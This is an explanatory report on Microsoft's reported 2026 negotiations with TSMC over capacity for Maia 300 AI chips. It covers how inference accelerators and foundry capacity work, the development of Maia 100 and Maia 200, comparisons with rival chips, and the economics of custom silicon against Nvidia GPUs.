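# Microsoft's reported talks with TSMC over capacity for more than 300,000 Maia AI chips

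## AI chips, foundries and the meaning of manufacturing capacity

In August 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft was negotiating with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for other companies, over capacity for more than 300,000 units of Microsoft's next AI chip, for delivery in 2027. Business Standard's *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026) relayed the report. Microsoft presented the chip, Maia 300, on 12 October 2026 and announced that from 2027 it would install enough of them to draw several gigawatts of electricity. That could mean more than a million chips in 2027, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026). The 300,000 is a quantity under negotiation with a manufacturer and the million is a deployment plan, so comparing them requires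 some knowledge of how such chips are made.

Maia 300 is an AI accelerator, a processor specialized for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia designs and sells. Maia is a custom chip, which Microsoft designs for its own data centers instead of buying a finished product. Amazon and Google began designing their own AI chips years before Microsoft. Amazon's is called Trainium, and Google's is the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit).

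### Training, prefill and decode

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running enormous amounts of text through the model, measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights to reduce it. This takes weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, without changing the weights. A company trains a given model once or a few times, but it pays for inference with every request, so inference costs grow with use. Microsoft designed Maia 300 for inference.

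The model handles text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one, and it answers a request in two phases. The first, prefill, processes the prompt. The chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together because they are available from the start. The second, decode, writes the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), every decode step loads all the weights from memory, plus the stored context of the conversation, to produce a single token.

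Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and runs on an imaginary accelerator that fetches 10 terabytes per second from memory and performs 10^16 operations per second. Each token requires about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A prompt of 2,000 tokens then needs 40 milliseconds of arithmetic, while fetching the weights once takes 10 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode, the chip fetches the same 100 gigabytes for each token, which takes 10 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only 20 microseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes five seconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for the 2,000-token prompt.

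Engineers express this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to inference. A chip's speed on a task cannot exceed the smaller of P and B × I, where P is the chip's peak rate of arithmetic, B is its memory bandwidth (the rate at which data arrive from memory), and I is the number of operations the task performs on each byte it fetches. The imaginary chip needs 1,000 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. The 2,000-token prefill performs 4,000 per byte, and decode for a single user performs two.

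Operators can narrow the gap by batching, which means fetching the weights once to produce the next token for many users. In the example, 500 simultaneous users would be enough to balance the chip if it fetched only the weights, but it also has to fetch a key-value cache. The system builds this cache during prefill to store intermediate results for every token so far, which saves it from recomputing the whole conversation at each step. Every conversation has its own cache, so batching does not let users share these fetches. With long documents the cache can be as large as the weights or larger, and the chip has to reread it for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* concludes that the cache limits decode speed more than model size does.

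Prefill resembles training, which also processes long stretches of text in parallel. Decode does not, and for a long time nobody built mainstream hardware around it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (January 2026) says that inference versions of GPUs and TPUs were historically scaled-down training systems, with fewer chips or less memory. It also notes that operators often run the two phases on separate servers, which lets them tune each one.

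A large chip order also creates demand for memory and electricity. Fast decode requires a lot of fast memory beside every processor, and that memory comes from different manufacturers than the processor. Because a data center has a fixed supply of electricity, operators compare systems by tokens per megawatt, the rate at which a system produces tokens for each megawatt it draws.

### From design to data center

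Design is the longest phase. Microsoft's engineers lay out the circuits for a particular process node, meaning one generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's N3 is a 3-nanometer-class node and its N2P is a 2-nanometer-class one, but these numbers are labels and no longer measure any part of the transistor. Moving a finished design to another node means redoing much of the work, because designers use rule files and ready-made circuit blocks made for the node they have chosen. The transistors can also differ in structure. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC describes N3 as a process with fin-shaped transistors and N2, the parent of N2P, as its first with nanosheets. The design phase ends with the tape-out, when the designer hands the final layout to the manufacturer.

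TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It has worked this way since 1987 and sells no chips under its own name, so it does not compete with its customers, of which it had 534 in 2025. Its factories, called fabs, build many copies of a chip at once, layer by layer, on 300 mm silicon discs called wafers. Processing a wafer at an advanced node usually takes three to five months.

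TSMC puts its total capacity for 2025 at more than 17 million wafers, with smaller wafers converted to their 300 mm equivalent. This total is a poor guide to the capacity available for any one chip, because it covers 305 different technologies, some of them decades old, and a line that makes chips for cars cannot simply switch to N2P.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. It falls as chips get larger, because a single speck in the wrong place can ruin a whole chip. In the simplest model, defects land at random and the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the chip in square centimeters. With one defect per 10 square centimeters, 45% of chips measuring 8 square centimeters would work, compared with 67% of chips half that size.

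One reason to build a processor from chiplets, small chips joined in one package, is that the manufacturer can test them before joining them and throw away only the bad ones. The chiplets can also be made with different manufacturing processes. The Express Tribune reported that Maia 300 uses 2-nanometer technology for its main computing functions and cheaper 3-nanometer technology for tasks such as moving data off the processor. Using two processes makes planning harder, because Microsoft needs wafers from both in matching numbers and at the right time.

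After wafer production, the chips go through a first round of testing while still on the wafer. A machine then cuts the wafer apart, and the good chips go on to advanced packaging, which joins chiplets and memory in one package. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that thousands of very short connections can carry data at once. HBM3E and HBM4 are successive generations of HBM. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, which itself takes months to produce.

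TSMC's main family of packaging methods is CoWoS, short for chip on wafer on substrate. The processor chips and HBM stacks usually sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that connects them. TSMC does much of this work itself, and specialist packaging and testing firms do some of it. Packaging and final tests typically add one to three months. A fault at this stage is expensive because it can ruin both working chiplets and working memory.

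Finished packages then go into servers. Cloud companies usually hire contract electronics manufacturers to assemble the servers, which takes weeks, and installing them in the data center takes weeks more. *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026) describes a tray that holds four accelerators and a host processor, which runs the ordinary software around them. Each rack, a cabinet-sized unit with its own network switches and liquid cooling, holds 96 accelerators. Up to 128 racks form what Microsoft calls a superpod, with as many as 12,288 chips on one network. At 96 to a rack, 300,000 chips would fill 3,125 racks.

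These durations are industry norms, and Maia's may differ. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the previous-generation chip was running AI models within days of the first packaged part arriving, and the path from first silicon to first rack took less than half as long as in comparable programs. A fast start like this shortens the months between a working sample and regular use, but not the months each later wafer spends in the fab.

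### Why buyers reserve capacity, and what a reservation is

In chip manufacturing, capacity means the wafers and packaging slots that a foundry reserves for a customer over a period. Customers have to arrange it early because a foundry can add very little at short notice. For example, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that the building for the company's second Arizona fab was complete (Nenni, 2026, *TSMC 2025 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference*). TSMC planned to install the machines during 2026, and Wei expected high-volume production only in the second half of 2027, even though TSMC had already brought the schedule forward. Most of what TSMC can deliver in a given year therefore depends on decisions it made several years earlier.

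TSMC wants evidence of demand before it builds a fab, because an empty one would lose a great deal of money. Wei said the company would invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026 and that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. TSMC checks its customers' forecasts against its own view of the market. Wei had also spent months questioning the cloud companies, many of which were asking TSMC directly for capacity. He said TSMC now starts working with customers on new products at least two to three years ahead.

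Given that lead time, the summer 2026 talks described in the August report cannot have been the start of the project. Microsoft must have been designing for TSMC's process long before then to get chips in 2027, so the talks were more likely about volume. The schedule was still tight. Wafer production, packaging and testing together take around half a year, so production of a chip due early in 2027 has to start in the second half of 2026, when TSMC had also scheduled the first volume production on N2P.

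News reports often run together four stages that commit the parties to very different degrees:

- **Talks** commit nobody. The two sides discuss volumes, dates and prices, and a number that leaks out may be the buyer's wish, the foundry's offer or something in between.
- **A reservation** sets capacity aside. The customer may pay for it in advance: techsoda, a newsletter on Taiwan's technology industry, found in TSMC's annual report for 2024 that customers had prepaid NT$291.1 billion that year, roughly US$9 billion, to secure future capacity.
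- **An order** instructs the foundry to make a particular product in a particular quantity. It tends to come late. The same annual report explains that foundry customers generally do not order a given type of product far ahead, because designs change too quickly.
- **A delivery** is finished chips in the customer's hands.

Because orders come late, the absence of one in August 2026 would be weak evidence about how serious Microsoft was. A reservation is also less definite than a chip count suggests, because the foundry sets aside wafers and packaging slots, and converting these into chips requires assuming a yield. If a wafer has room for 140 chips, a 70% yield gives 98 good ones and a 50% yield gives 70. The eventual yield is hard to predict on a process as new as N2P, so "capacity for more than 300,000 chips" depends on an estimate of it.

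Capacity at TSMC does not secure everything a finished accelerator needs. Buyers generally arrange high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under separate contracts with memory makers, and a shortage of it can delay accelerators even when their processors are ready. Once delivered, the chips also need racks, cooling and a large enough grid connection before they can run. The August report concerned chips for delivery in 2027, whereas Microsoft's October plan concerned chips operating in data centers.

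## Maia 100 and Maia 200, from November 2023 to August 2026

### Maia 100

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. Amazon, Google and Meta had already shown their own chips, as Patel and Xie noted in *Microsoft Infrastructure* (2023). TSMC made Maia 100, which has 105 billion transistors, on a 5-nanometer process. Microsoft said the Maia series was for both training and inference, with intended workloads including OpenAI's models, Bing, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

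Detailed specifications followed in August 2024 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024) described a chip of about 820 mm² with 64 GB of HBM2E, already an old generation of memory, and a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. Nvidia's H100, which Microsoft already rented out to customers, had 80 GB of newer memory at 3.35 terabytes per second. ServeTheHome (2024), a site that covers server hardware, saw an advantage in the older memory because Microsoft did not have to compete with Nvidia and AMD for the latest HBM.

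The drawback is slow decoding. The example model from earlier, with 100 billion weights of one byte each, does not fit in 64 GB, so it needs at least two Maia 100 chips. Even with their combined bandwidth, fetching the weights takes 28 milliseconds per token.

Microsoft used SRAM and compact number formats to ease the load on this memory. Maia 100 had about 500 MB of SRAM, which is fast memory that sits on the processor itself and takes up a lot of its area. Xu and Ramakrishnan listed peak rates of 3 × 10^15 operations per second with 6-bit numbers, half that with 9-bit numbers, and 0.8 × 10^15 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. The compact formats belong to a family called Microscaling (MX), in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor, so each number needs only a few bits of its own. Microsoft had published an MX standard with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm, and called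 Maia 100 its first implementation. The standard has no 9-bit format, which may be why NAND Research's *Research Note* on Maia 200 calls the older chip's formats proprietary.

Each Maia 100 has twelve Ethernet ports of 400 gigabits per second. According to Lockwood's technical notes, *Maia 100*, four chips share a server, and each chip uses nine ports to reach its three neighbors and three to reach the switches outside. That would explain why Microsoft's slides give two rates, 4,800 gigabits per second for exchanges that can use all twelve ports and 1,200 for traffic from any chip to any other, which the three outside ports limit. Microsoft designed the chip for up to 700 watts but budgeted 500 in operation. A liquid-cooling cabinet beside each rack, which Microsoft called a sidekick, let the company install the racks in its existing data centers.

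Microsoft gave no production figure for Maia 100. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Reveals Custom 128-Core Arm Datacenter CPU, Massive Maia 100 GPU* said only that "initial servers" were online. Maginative's *Microsoft Unveils Azure Maia 100 and Cobalt 100 Chips* reported that Microsoft was then testing the chip with GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

Accounts of how Microsoft used Maia 100 afterwards conflict, but none of those cited here describes large-scale use. Xu and Ramakrishnan said its purpose was to run OpenAI models in production, and ServeTheHome understood in 2024 that it was doing so. Russinovich's slide on accelerators in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation* marked the current Nvidia and AMD chips as available and Maia 100 as internal. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay,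 trails Nvidia’s Blackwell*, which summarizes a June 2025 report by The Information, says Microsoft was still only testing Maia 100 and did not use it for ChatGPT or Copilot. It also dates the chip's development to 2019, when the goal was image processing.

### The delays of 2025

The same June 2025 report, by Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu of The Information, was mainly about Maia 100's successor. Microsoft had planned to mass-produce the new chip, code-named Braga, in 2025, but production had slipped by at least six months, into 2026. Deborah Sophia of Reuters wrote that the report cited three people involved in the work and that Microsoft did not immediately respond to a request for comment. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* later identified Braga as Maia 200.

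The three people blamed unexpected design changes, a staff shortage and high turnover. These problems made each other worse. OpenAI asked for new features late in development, and the chip became unstable in simulations after engineers added them. Designers use simulations to find faults before tape-out, because a fault found later can delay manufacturing by months. Managers still kept the original date for freezing the design. Many engineers resigned under the pressure, and some teams lost up to 20% of their members, according to TechSpot.

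The Information's *Microsoft’s Homegrown AI Chip Effort Shows Signs of Life After Slow Start*, the August 2026 report that also revealed the TSMC talks, added that Maia 200 had missed Microsoft's internal goals in early tests. All these explanations come from unnamed people who spoke to one publication. The reported length of the delay is easier to check, and it is consistent with a January 2026 launch.

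The delay also disrupted plans for later chips. Microsoft had canceled a separate training chip in early 2024 and had intended to follow Braga with Braga-R in 2026 and Clea in 2027, all three for inference. Ma (2025), in *Microsoft Scales Back Ambitions for AI Chips to Overcome Delays*, reported in July that the company was revising this roadmap. Zafar, in *Microsoft’s In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA*, described the new plan as an interim chip for 2027, probably named Maia 280, that would link two Braga chips. Microsoft's executives hoped it would beat Nvidia's 2027 chips by up to 30%, apparently in performance per watt. They also wanted to eventually make hundreds of thousands of chips a year, a volume similar to the one in the reported talks with TSMC a year later.

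### Maia 200

Microsoft launched Maia 200, an inference chip, on 26 January 2026. TSMC makes it on its 3-nanometer N3 process. The chip has more than 140 billion transistors, 216 GB of HBM3E with 7 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and 272 MB of SRAM. Its peak speed is about 10 petaflops in the 4-bit format FP4 and 5 petaflops in the 8-bit format FP8 (one petaflop is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second). Microsoft gives the chip's power limit as 750 watts.

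The processor is a single 820 mm² piece of silicon, according to ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). NAND Research puts the largest area that current lithography machines can print at 858 mm². Chips this large often contain a defect, so Microsoft's engineers included spare compute blocks and spare SRAM to keep a chip usable even if a few parts are faulty. NAND Research estimates that each chip has 96 compute blocks, of which about 88 are in use.

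Maia 200 has 3.4 times as much HBM as Maia 100 and 3.9 times the bandwidth. Rooprai (2026), in *Anthropic in talks to use Microsoft's AI chips, The Information reports*, wrote that Maia 200 has a significant amount of SRAM, which can speed up chatbots with many simultaneous users, but it has only a little over half as much as Maia 100. NAND Research estimates that the total speed of the SRAM fell by about 60% and warns that some workloads could suffer. The tradeoff makes sense for language models because their weights and key-value caches run to many gigabytes and would not fit in either chip's SRAM.

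### How data reach the arithmetic units

If weights and caches fill the HBM, reading all of it once takes 31 milliseconds, which would limit the chip to 32 decode steps per second. Much of the design is meant to avoid reading anything from HBM twice. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes how data move through the chip. The basic unit is the tile, a small processor with its own SRAM. Several tiles form a cluster, with a larger SRAM that they share, and several clusters make up the chip.

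When the chip multiplies a table of weights by the numbers that represent the current tokens, a copying circuit called a DMA (direct memory access) engine fetches a block of weights from HBM into a cluster's shared SRAM. If several clusters need the same block, the chip reads it from HBM once and sends a copy to each. A second DMA engine, inside the tile, then moves smaller pieces from the shared SRAM into the tile's own SRAM. On the way, a conversion circuit can expand compactly stored numbers into the format the arithmetic needs.

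The tile's tensor unit then multiplies the numbers and adds up the products. The partial sums stay in the tile's SRAM until they are complete, which avoids writing them to HBM and reading them back. A vector processor in the same tile does the other arithmetic a language model needs, such as rescaling the results. The output often stays in SRAM as the input to the next operation.

The chip overlaps these steps to save time. While the tensor unit works on one block of weights, the DMA engines load another. Hardware signals called semaphores hold back each command until its input has arrived and there is room for its output. If loading a block takes 10 microseconds and multiplying it takes 6, each block takes about 10 microseconds with overlap, compared with 16 without it. The longer step still limits the speed, and in decode that is usually the loading.

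The compiler or the programmer must plan each movement of data in Maia 200's SRAM in advance, because the SRAM has no mechanism to manage this automatically. In many processors, a cache does so by keeping data close if the program is likely to need it again. Microsoft called Maia 200's approach "software-defined local access" at Hot Chips in August 2026. It makes timing predictable and lets engineers keep important data in SRAM for as long as they like, but it also makes the chip's speed depend heavily on the quality of the plan.

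### Why use 4-bit numbers?

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. In the usual version of FP4, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Weights are often much smaller than these values, so software stores them in blocks that share a scale factor, as the MX formats do. With a factor of 1/64, for example, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 2, which represents 2 × 1/64, or about 0.031. The error is around 8%, but a model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs at a time, and many of the errors cancel out.

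The 100-billion-weight model takes up 100 GB in FP8 and 50 GB in FP4, so the minimum time one Maia 200 needs to fetch the weights for a token falls from 14 milliseconds to 7. FP4 also doubles the peak rate of arithmetic, because narrower numbers need smaller multiplication circuits and more of these fit on the chip. Prefill gains mostly from the faster arithmetic and decode mostly from the smaller weights. Because arithmetic and weight fetching both become twice as fast, the number of users needed to keep the arithmetic units busy stays at about 360, ignoring the key-value cache.

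Dighe and Levin say industry results show that FP4 can preserve a model's accuracy, but give no measurements for any particular model. Engineers choose a format for each part of a model. Maia 200 can multiply FP4 weights by FP8 activations (the intermediate numbers that change with every request). Its vector processors handle 16-bit and 32-bit formats for the most sensitive steps. BF16 runs at about 1.27 petaflops, an eighth of the FP4 rate, so NAND Research expects that customers whose models need BF16 may have to use more expensive GPUs.

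### From four chips to 6,144

Four Maia 200 chips share a tray, each linked directly to the other three without a switch. When a model is too large or too slow on one chip, operators can divide every table of weights among the four. Each chip then fetches only a quarter of the weights, which cuts the minimum time per token for the example model in FP8 from 14 milliseconds to just under 4. The chips have to combine their partial results many times per token, because a large model has dozens of layers and each layer needs the complete output of the one before. The direct links avoid the delay that a switch would add each time.

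Traffic beyond the tray goes over Ethernet, the usual networking standard in data centers. Across all its links, each chip can send 1.4 terabytes per second while receiving at the same rate. Switches inside each rack connect the trays, and a second tier of switches connects the racks. The full network joins 6,144 chips in 1,536 trays. ServeTheHome reported that Microsoft showed it spread over 128 racks, which works out to 48 chips per rack. NAND Research put the maximum size of Maia 100's network at 2,304 chips.

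In a standard two-tier network, half the ports on each lower switch connect to chips and half connect to upper switches, so switches with k ports can connect at most k²/2 chips at full speed. The limit is 2,048 chips with 64-port switches and 8,192 with 128-port switches. Lockwood infers that Microsoft connects 6,144 chips using 128-port switches, or an equivalent arrangement, and splits each chip's traffic across eight parallel networks.

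Nvidia connects its GPUs with its own technology, NVLink. Microsoft uses Ethernet, so it can buy switches from several suppliers, and adds its own protocol on top. The protocol's features include packet spraying, which sends the pieces of a message along many routes at once so that no single route becomes congested. Microsoft also built the network controller into the processor, which saves the cost and power of separate network cards. The disadvantage, according to NAND Research, is that Microsoft can improve the controller only when it makes a new chip.

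Many current models need this larger network because they are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Operators spread the experts over many chips, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts. Dighe and Levin argue that inference still requires much less coordination between distant chips than training does, so Microsoft could leave out the additional network that training clusters usually have.

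### Software

Most AI developers write models in PyTorch, an open-source programming framework, and most of that code runs on Nvidia GPUs. Microsoft had to make the code easy to move to Maia. For Maia 100, Xu and Ramakrishnan showed a PyTorch program that needed little more than a different device name to run on the chip. Such a program uses ready-made kernels, which are small routines for single operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers.

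Developers who need new kernels can write them in Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI that works on several makes of chip. A compiler then decides where to put the data and when to move it. Developers who want full control can use Microsoft's own low-level language, NPL (Nested Parallel Language), to place data in SRAM and schedule the work themselves. On Maia 100, an efficient version of attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, took hundreds of lines in Triton and thousands in the low-level language of the time.

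Microsoft opened a preview of the software kit to developers, startups and academics at the January launch. The kit includes a simulator, so they can test programs without a chip. NAND Research warned that customers should expect considerable work to adapt their models, and that code tuned for Maia's memory and network would be hard to move to other hardware. These drawbacks matter less to Microsoft, which runs a few models at enormous scale, so the engineering work on each model serves a very large number of requests.

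### Comparisons with other chips

At the launch, Microsoft compared Maia 200 with Amazon's Trainium 3 and Google's seventh-generation TPU. heise's *Microsoft Azure* reproduces the figures. The table below adds the B300, the top GPU in Nvidia's 2025 generation, with approximate figures from Nvidia's specifications.

| | Maia 200 | Trainium 3 | TPU v7 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4, petaflops | 10.1 | 2.5 | none listed | 15 |
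| Peak FP8, petaflops | 5.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Peak BF16, petaflops | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| HBM, GB | 216 | 144 | 192 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth, TB/s | 7.0 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Power, watts | 750 to 880 | 700 (estimate) | 1,000 (estimate) | up to 1,400 |

Microsoft claimed that Maia has three times the FP4 performance of Trainium 3, although its own figures give a ratio of four. The comparison favors Maia because Trainium 3 is no faster in FP4 than in FP8 and, as heise noted, Amazon aims it mainly at training. Maia is 10% faster than the TPU in FP8, but the TPU is almost twice as fast in BF16.

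The B300 is stronger than Maia 200 in most respects but uses far more power. It is about 50% ahead in peak FP4 arithmetic but only 14% ahead in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. Per watt, Maia 200 is ahead in bandwidth and in both FP4 and FP8 arithmetic, even at the 880 watts estimated in heise's table. Heise was unsure whether that number included the memory and the network ports. Companies do not all define chip power the same way, and none of these numbers covers cooling, switches or host processors.

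Peak figures are calculated as if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Some also include the gain from sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero and can double the nominal rate. The 20 petaflops in FP4 that heise quotes for Nvidia's GB200 include this gain, so they are not comparable with Maia's 10.

Microsoft published some measured results at Hot Chips in August 2026. In ServeTheHome's account of the talk, plain matrix multiplication came very close to the roofline model's limit. Attention reached 1.65 petaflops, a third of the FP8 peak and a sixth of the FP4 peak. That is more than the chip can do in BF16, so at least part of the calculation must have used a narrower format. Attention is slower because it alternates between matrix multiplication and other arithmetic, and the vector processors that do the other arithmetic have to keep up with the tensor units.

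The network's measured speed also varied with the task. It reached almost 1.3 terabytes per second when chips added up numbers and shared the totals, as they do after splitting a table of weights. It peaked at 0.66 terabytes per second when every chip sent different data to every other chip, as in a mixture-of-experts model.

These are Microsoft's own tests of single operations. Peak figures don't measure how many tokens per second a complete system produces with a given model, response time and number of users, which an operator choosing between chips would want to know.

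### The claim of 30% better performance per dollar

Microsoft's main argument for Maia 200 was cost. It said the chip delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest generation of hardware in its fleet. It did not name that hardware, but the most likely candidate is Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300 and which Microsoft had been installing in 2025.

Some outlets changed the comparison. Creative Strategies' *FY26 Q2* described the improvement as "versus prior generation", which readers would take to mean Maia 100. Microsoft had barely used that chip, so an advantage over it would be little help in deciding whether to keep buying GPUs. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar* applied the claim to Amazon and Google, but Microsoft had compared Maia 200 with their chips only on technical specifications.

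Microsoft has used more than one measure. On its January 2026 earnings call, it spoke of total cost of ownership, which includes the purchase price and running costs such as electricity. In April, it claimed over 30% more tokens per dollar than the latest silicon in its fleet, and in July it again gave a figure of 30% against the latest hardware in its fleet. The hardware that counted as "latest" may have changed between January and July as new GPUs arrived.

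In August 2026, The Information reported that Microsoft had told investors in July that operating costs for OpenAI's and Microsoft's models were 30% to 40% lower on Maia 200 than on Nvidia's most advanced chips. That would mean 43% to 67% more tokens per dollar. Microsoft's public claim of 30% more tokens per dollar, which is equivalent to a 23% lower cost per token, is weaker but safer to rely on.

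Even that claim is hard for outsiders to check, because Microsoft has not published the prices, models or response times behind it. The treatment of design costs could also change the result, because designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a million. If designing Maia 200 had cost $1 billion, for instance, that would add $20,000 to the cost of each chip in a run of 50,000, but only $1,000 in a run of a million. A calculation that leaves out money already spent on design is reasonable for deciding whether to make more chips, but it does not show whether the whole program has saved money.

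### Deployment and volume

The first Maia 200 chips went into a data center near Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft said it would use them to run OpenAI's GPT-5.2, among other models, for Microsoft 365 Copilot and for Foundry, its service for companies that build AI applications. Its Superintelligence team, which develops Microsoft's own models, would use the chips to generate artificial training data and for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and is trained to favor the better ones, so an inference chip can handle much of the computation.

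A site near Phoenix, Arizona, came next, and both sites were running by late April. Chief executive Satya Nadella said in June that two data centers were using the chip and that Microsoft planned to expand to more, some of them abroad. The number was still two in late July, according to The Information. Microsoft was the only user. It ran OpenAI's models and its own MAI models on the chips but still relied on Nvidia for most of its Copilot software. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) had noted at the launch that it was unclear when Azure customers would be able to use Maia servers.

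The Information reported that production had reached tens of thousands of chips by August 2026. In Reuters' *Microsoft plans to unveil next-generation AI chip in September, The Information reports*, Microsoft said that it did not share production volumes and that the reported figures did not reflect the scale of its program. It did not say which figures it meant or provide its own.

Tens of thousands is a substantial number for a chip that had been in use for about half a year, and far more than a trial would need. At 6,144 chips per network, 30,000 would fill almost five networks. But the number is small for a company of Microsoft's size. At 750 watts each, even 90,000 chips would draw less than 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment, whereas Microsoft said in April that it had added a gigawatt of data center capacity in a single quarter.

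## Why cloud companies sought alternatives to Nvidia, 2025 and 2026

Cloud companies looked for alternatives to Nvidia because its chips were expensive and in short supply, according to an August 2026 Bloomberg story in Business Standard. Designing their own chips can help with the price, but it only partly solves the supply problem because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all depend on TSMC.

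### Nvidia's margin

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, meaning that goods it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to make. Research, salaries and other operating expenses took another $8. The company expected a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of NVIDIA's filing with the US securities regulator.

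The filing also listed $60.1 billion in quarterly sales to hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. If those sales had the same margin as the whole company, the hyperscalers paid Nvidia about $45 billion more than the equipment cost to make.

A company that designs its own chip cannot recover all of that. It still pays TSMC and the memory makers, often for smaller volumes than Nvidia buys. It usually also hires a design partner, which charges its own margin. Google works with Broadcom and MediaTek, and the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo considers Broadcom's work on one of the inference TPUs especially profitable (quoted in 黃, 2026, *雲端營收翻倍 Google仍燒91億現金*). The cloud company also pays its chip and software engineers for years before the first chip is in use.

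### A break-even example

A company has to make N = F / (r × G − C) custom chips before the design pays for itself. F is the fixed cost of designing the chip and writing its software, G is the price of a GPU, and C is the cost of making one custom chip. The factor r is the custom chip's speed on the company's own models divided by the GPU's speed. The formula multiplies G by r because a chip that runs at 70% of a GPU's speed replaces only 70% of a GPU.

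Companies rarely publish these numbers, so this example assumes a design cost (F) of $2 billion, a GPU price (G) of $40,000 and a cost per custom chip (C) of $16,000. At Nvidia's margin, a $40,000 GPU would cost about $10,000 to make, and C adds $6,000 to cover the design partner's fee and smaller volumes. If the two chips are equally fast, each custom chip saves $24,000 and the design pays for itself after about 83,000 chips.

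The calculation so far excludes data center costs. If each accelerator of either kind also needs $15,000 of server parts, networking, cooling and electricity over its life, slower chips cost more to host for the same amount of work because the company needs more of them.

| Speed relative to the GPU | Chips needed to break even, without hosting | Chips needed to break even, with hosting |
|---|---|---|
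| 100% | 83,000 | 83,000 |
| 80% | 125,000 | 154,000 |
| 70% | 167,000 | 267,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | never |

On these assumptions, 30,000 chips would not recover the design cost at any of these speeds, but 300,000 would if the chip were at least 70% as fast as the GPU. Using less power also helps by lowering hosting costs, and Maia 200 draws far less power than Nvidia's B300. If hosting the custom chip cost $10,000 instead of $15,000, a chip with 60% of the GPU's speed would break even at 286,000 units instead of a million.

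The result also depends heavily on Nvidia's price. If Nvidia charged $30,000, it would still have a gross margin of 67%, but a custom chip with 70% of the GPU's speed would save only $500, hosting included, and the company would need four million of them to break even. Nvidia could therefore make many custom chips uneconomic by giving up part of its margin. It has had little reason to cut its price while customers buy everything it can supply.

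A cloud company can use the threat of a custom chip to negotiate a lower GPU price, and it benefits from the discount even if its own chip never breaks even. A 5% discount on the hyperscalers' purchases would have saved them $3 billion in that quarter, more than the design cost in the example.

Google has given a rough indication of its actual savings. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud CEO*, reported that Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, said in September 2026 that Google's AI servers overall earn back their cost in less than two years, and that its own chips take half as long as GPUs. In the example, an equally fast custom chip costs $31,000 with hosting and a GPU costs $55,000. The custom chip would therefore take 56% as long if both earned the same rent, so Kurian's figure is plausible for a chip about as fast as a GPU. But payback periods for servers usually leave out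 the cost of designing the chip, and Google does not necessarily charge the same rent for both.

### The scale of TPU and Trainium

Google designed its first TPUs more than a decade ago for internal tasks such as voice recognition and translation, according to Vahdat (2026) in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. For years, outside customers could only rent them through Google's cloud. By July 2026 Google was also selling them as hardware, although Ghoshal (2026) noted in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that Google kept most of them.

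A TPU system includes chips, networking, compilers and other software. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that sales of these systems contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue doubled to $30.7 billion. Most of the revenue still came from ordinary cloud services. Google was also offering TPU systems through other providers, including Oracle.

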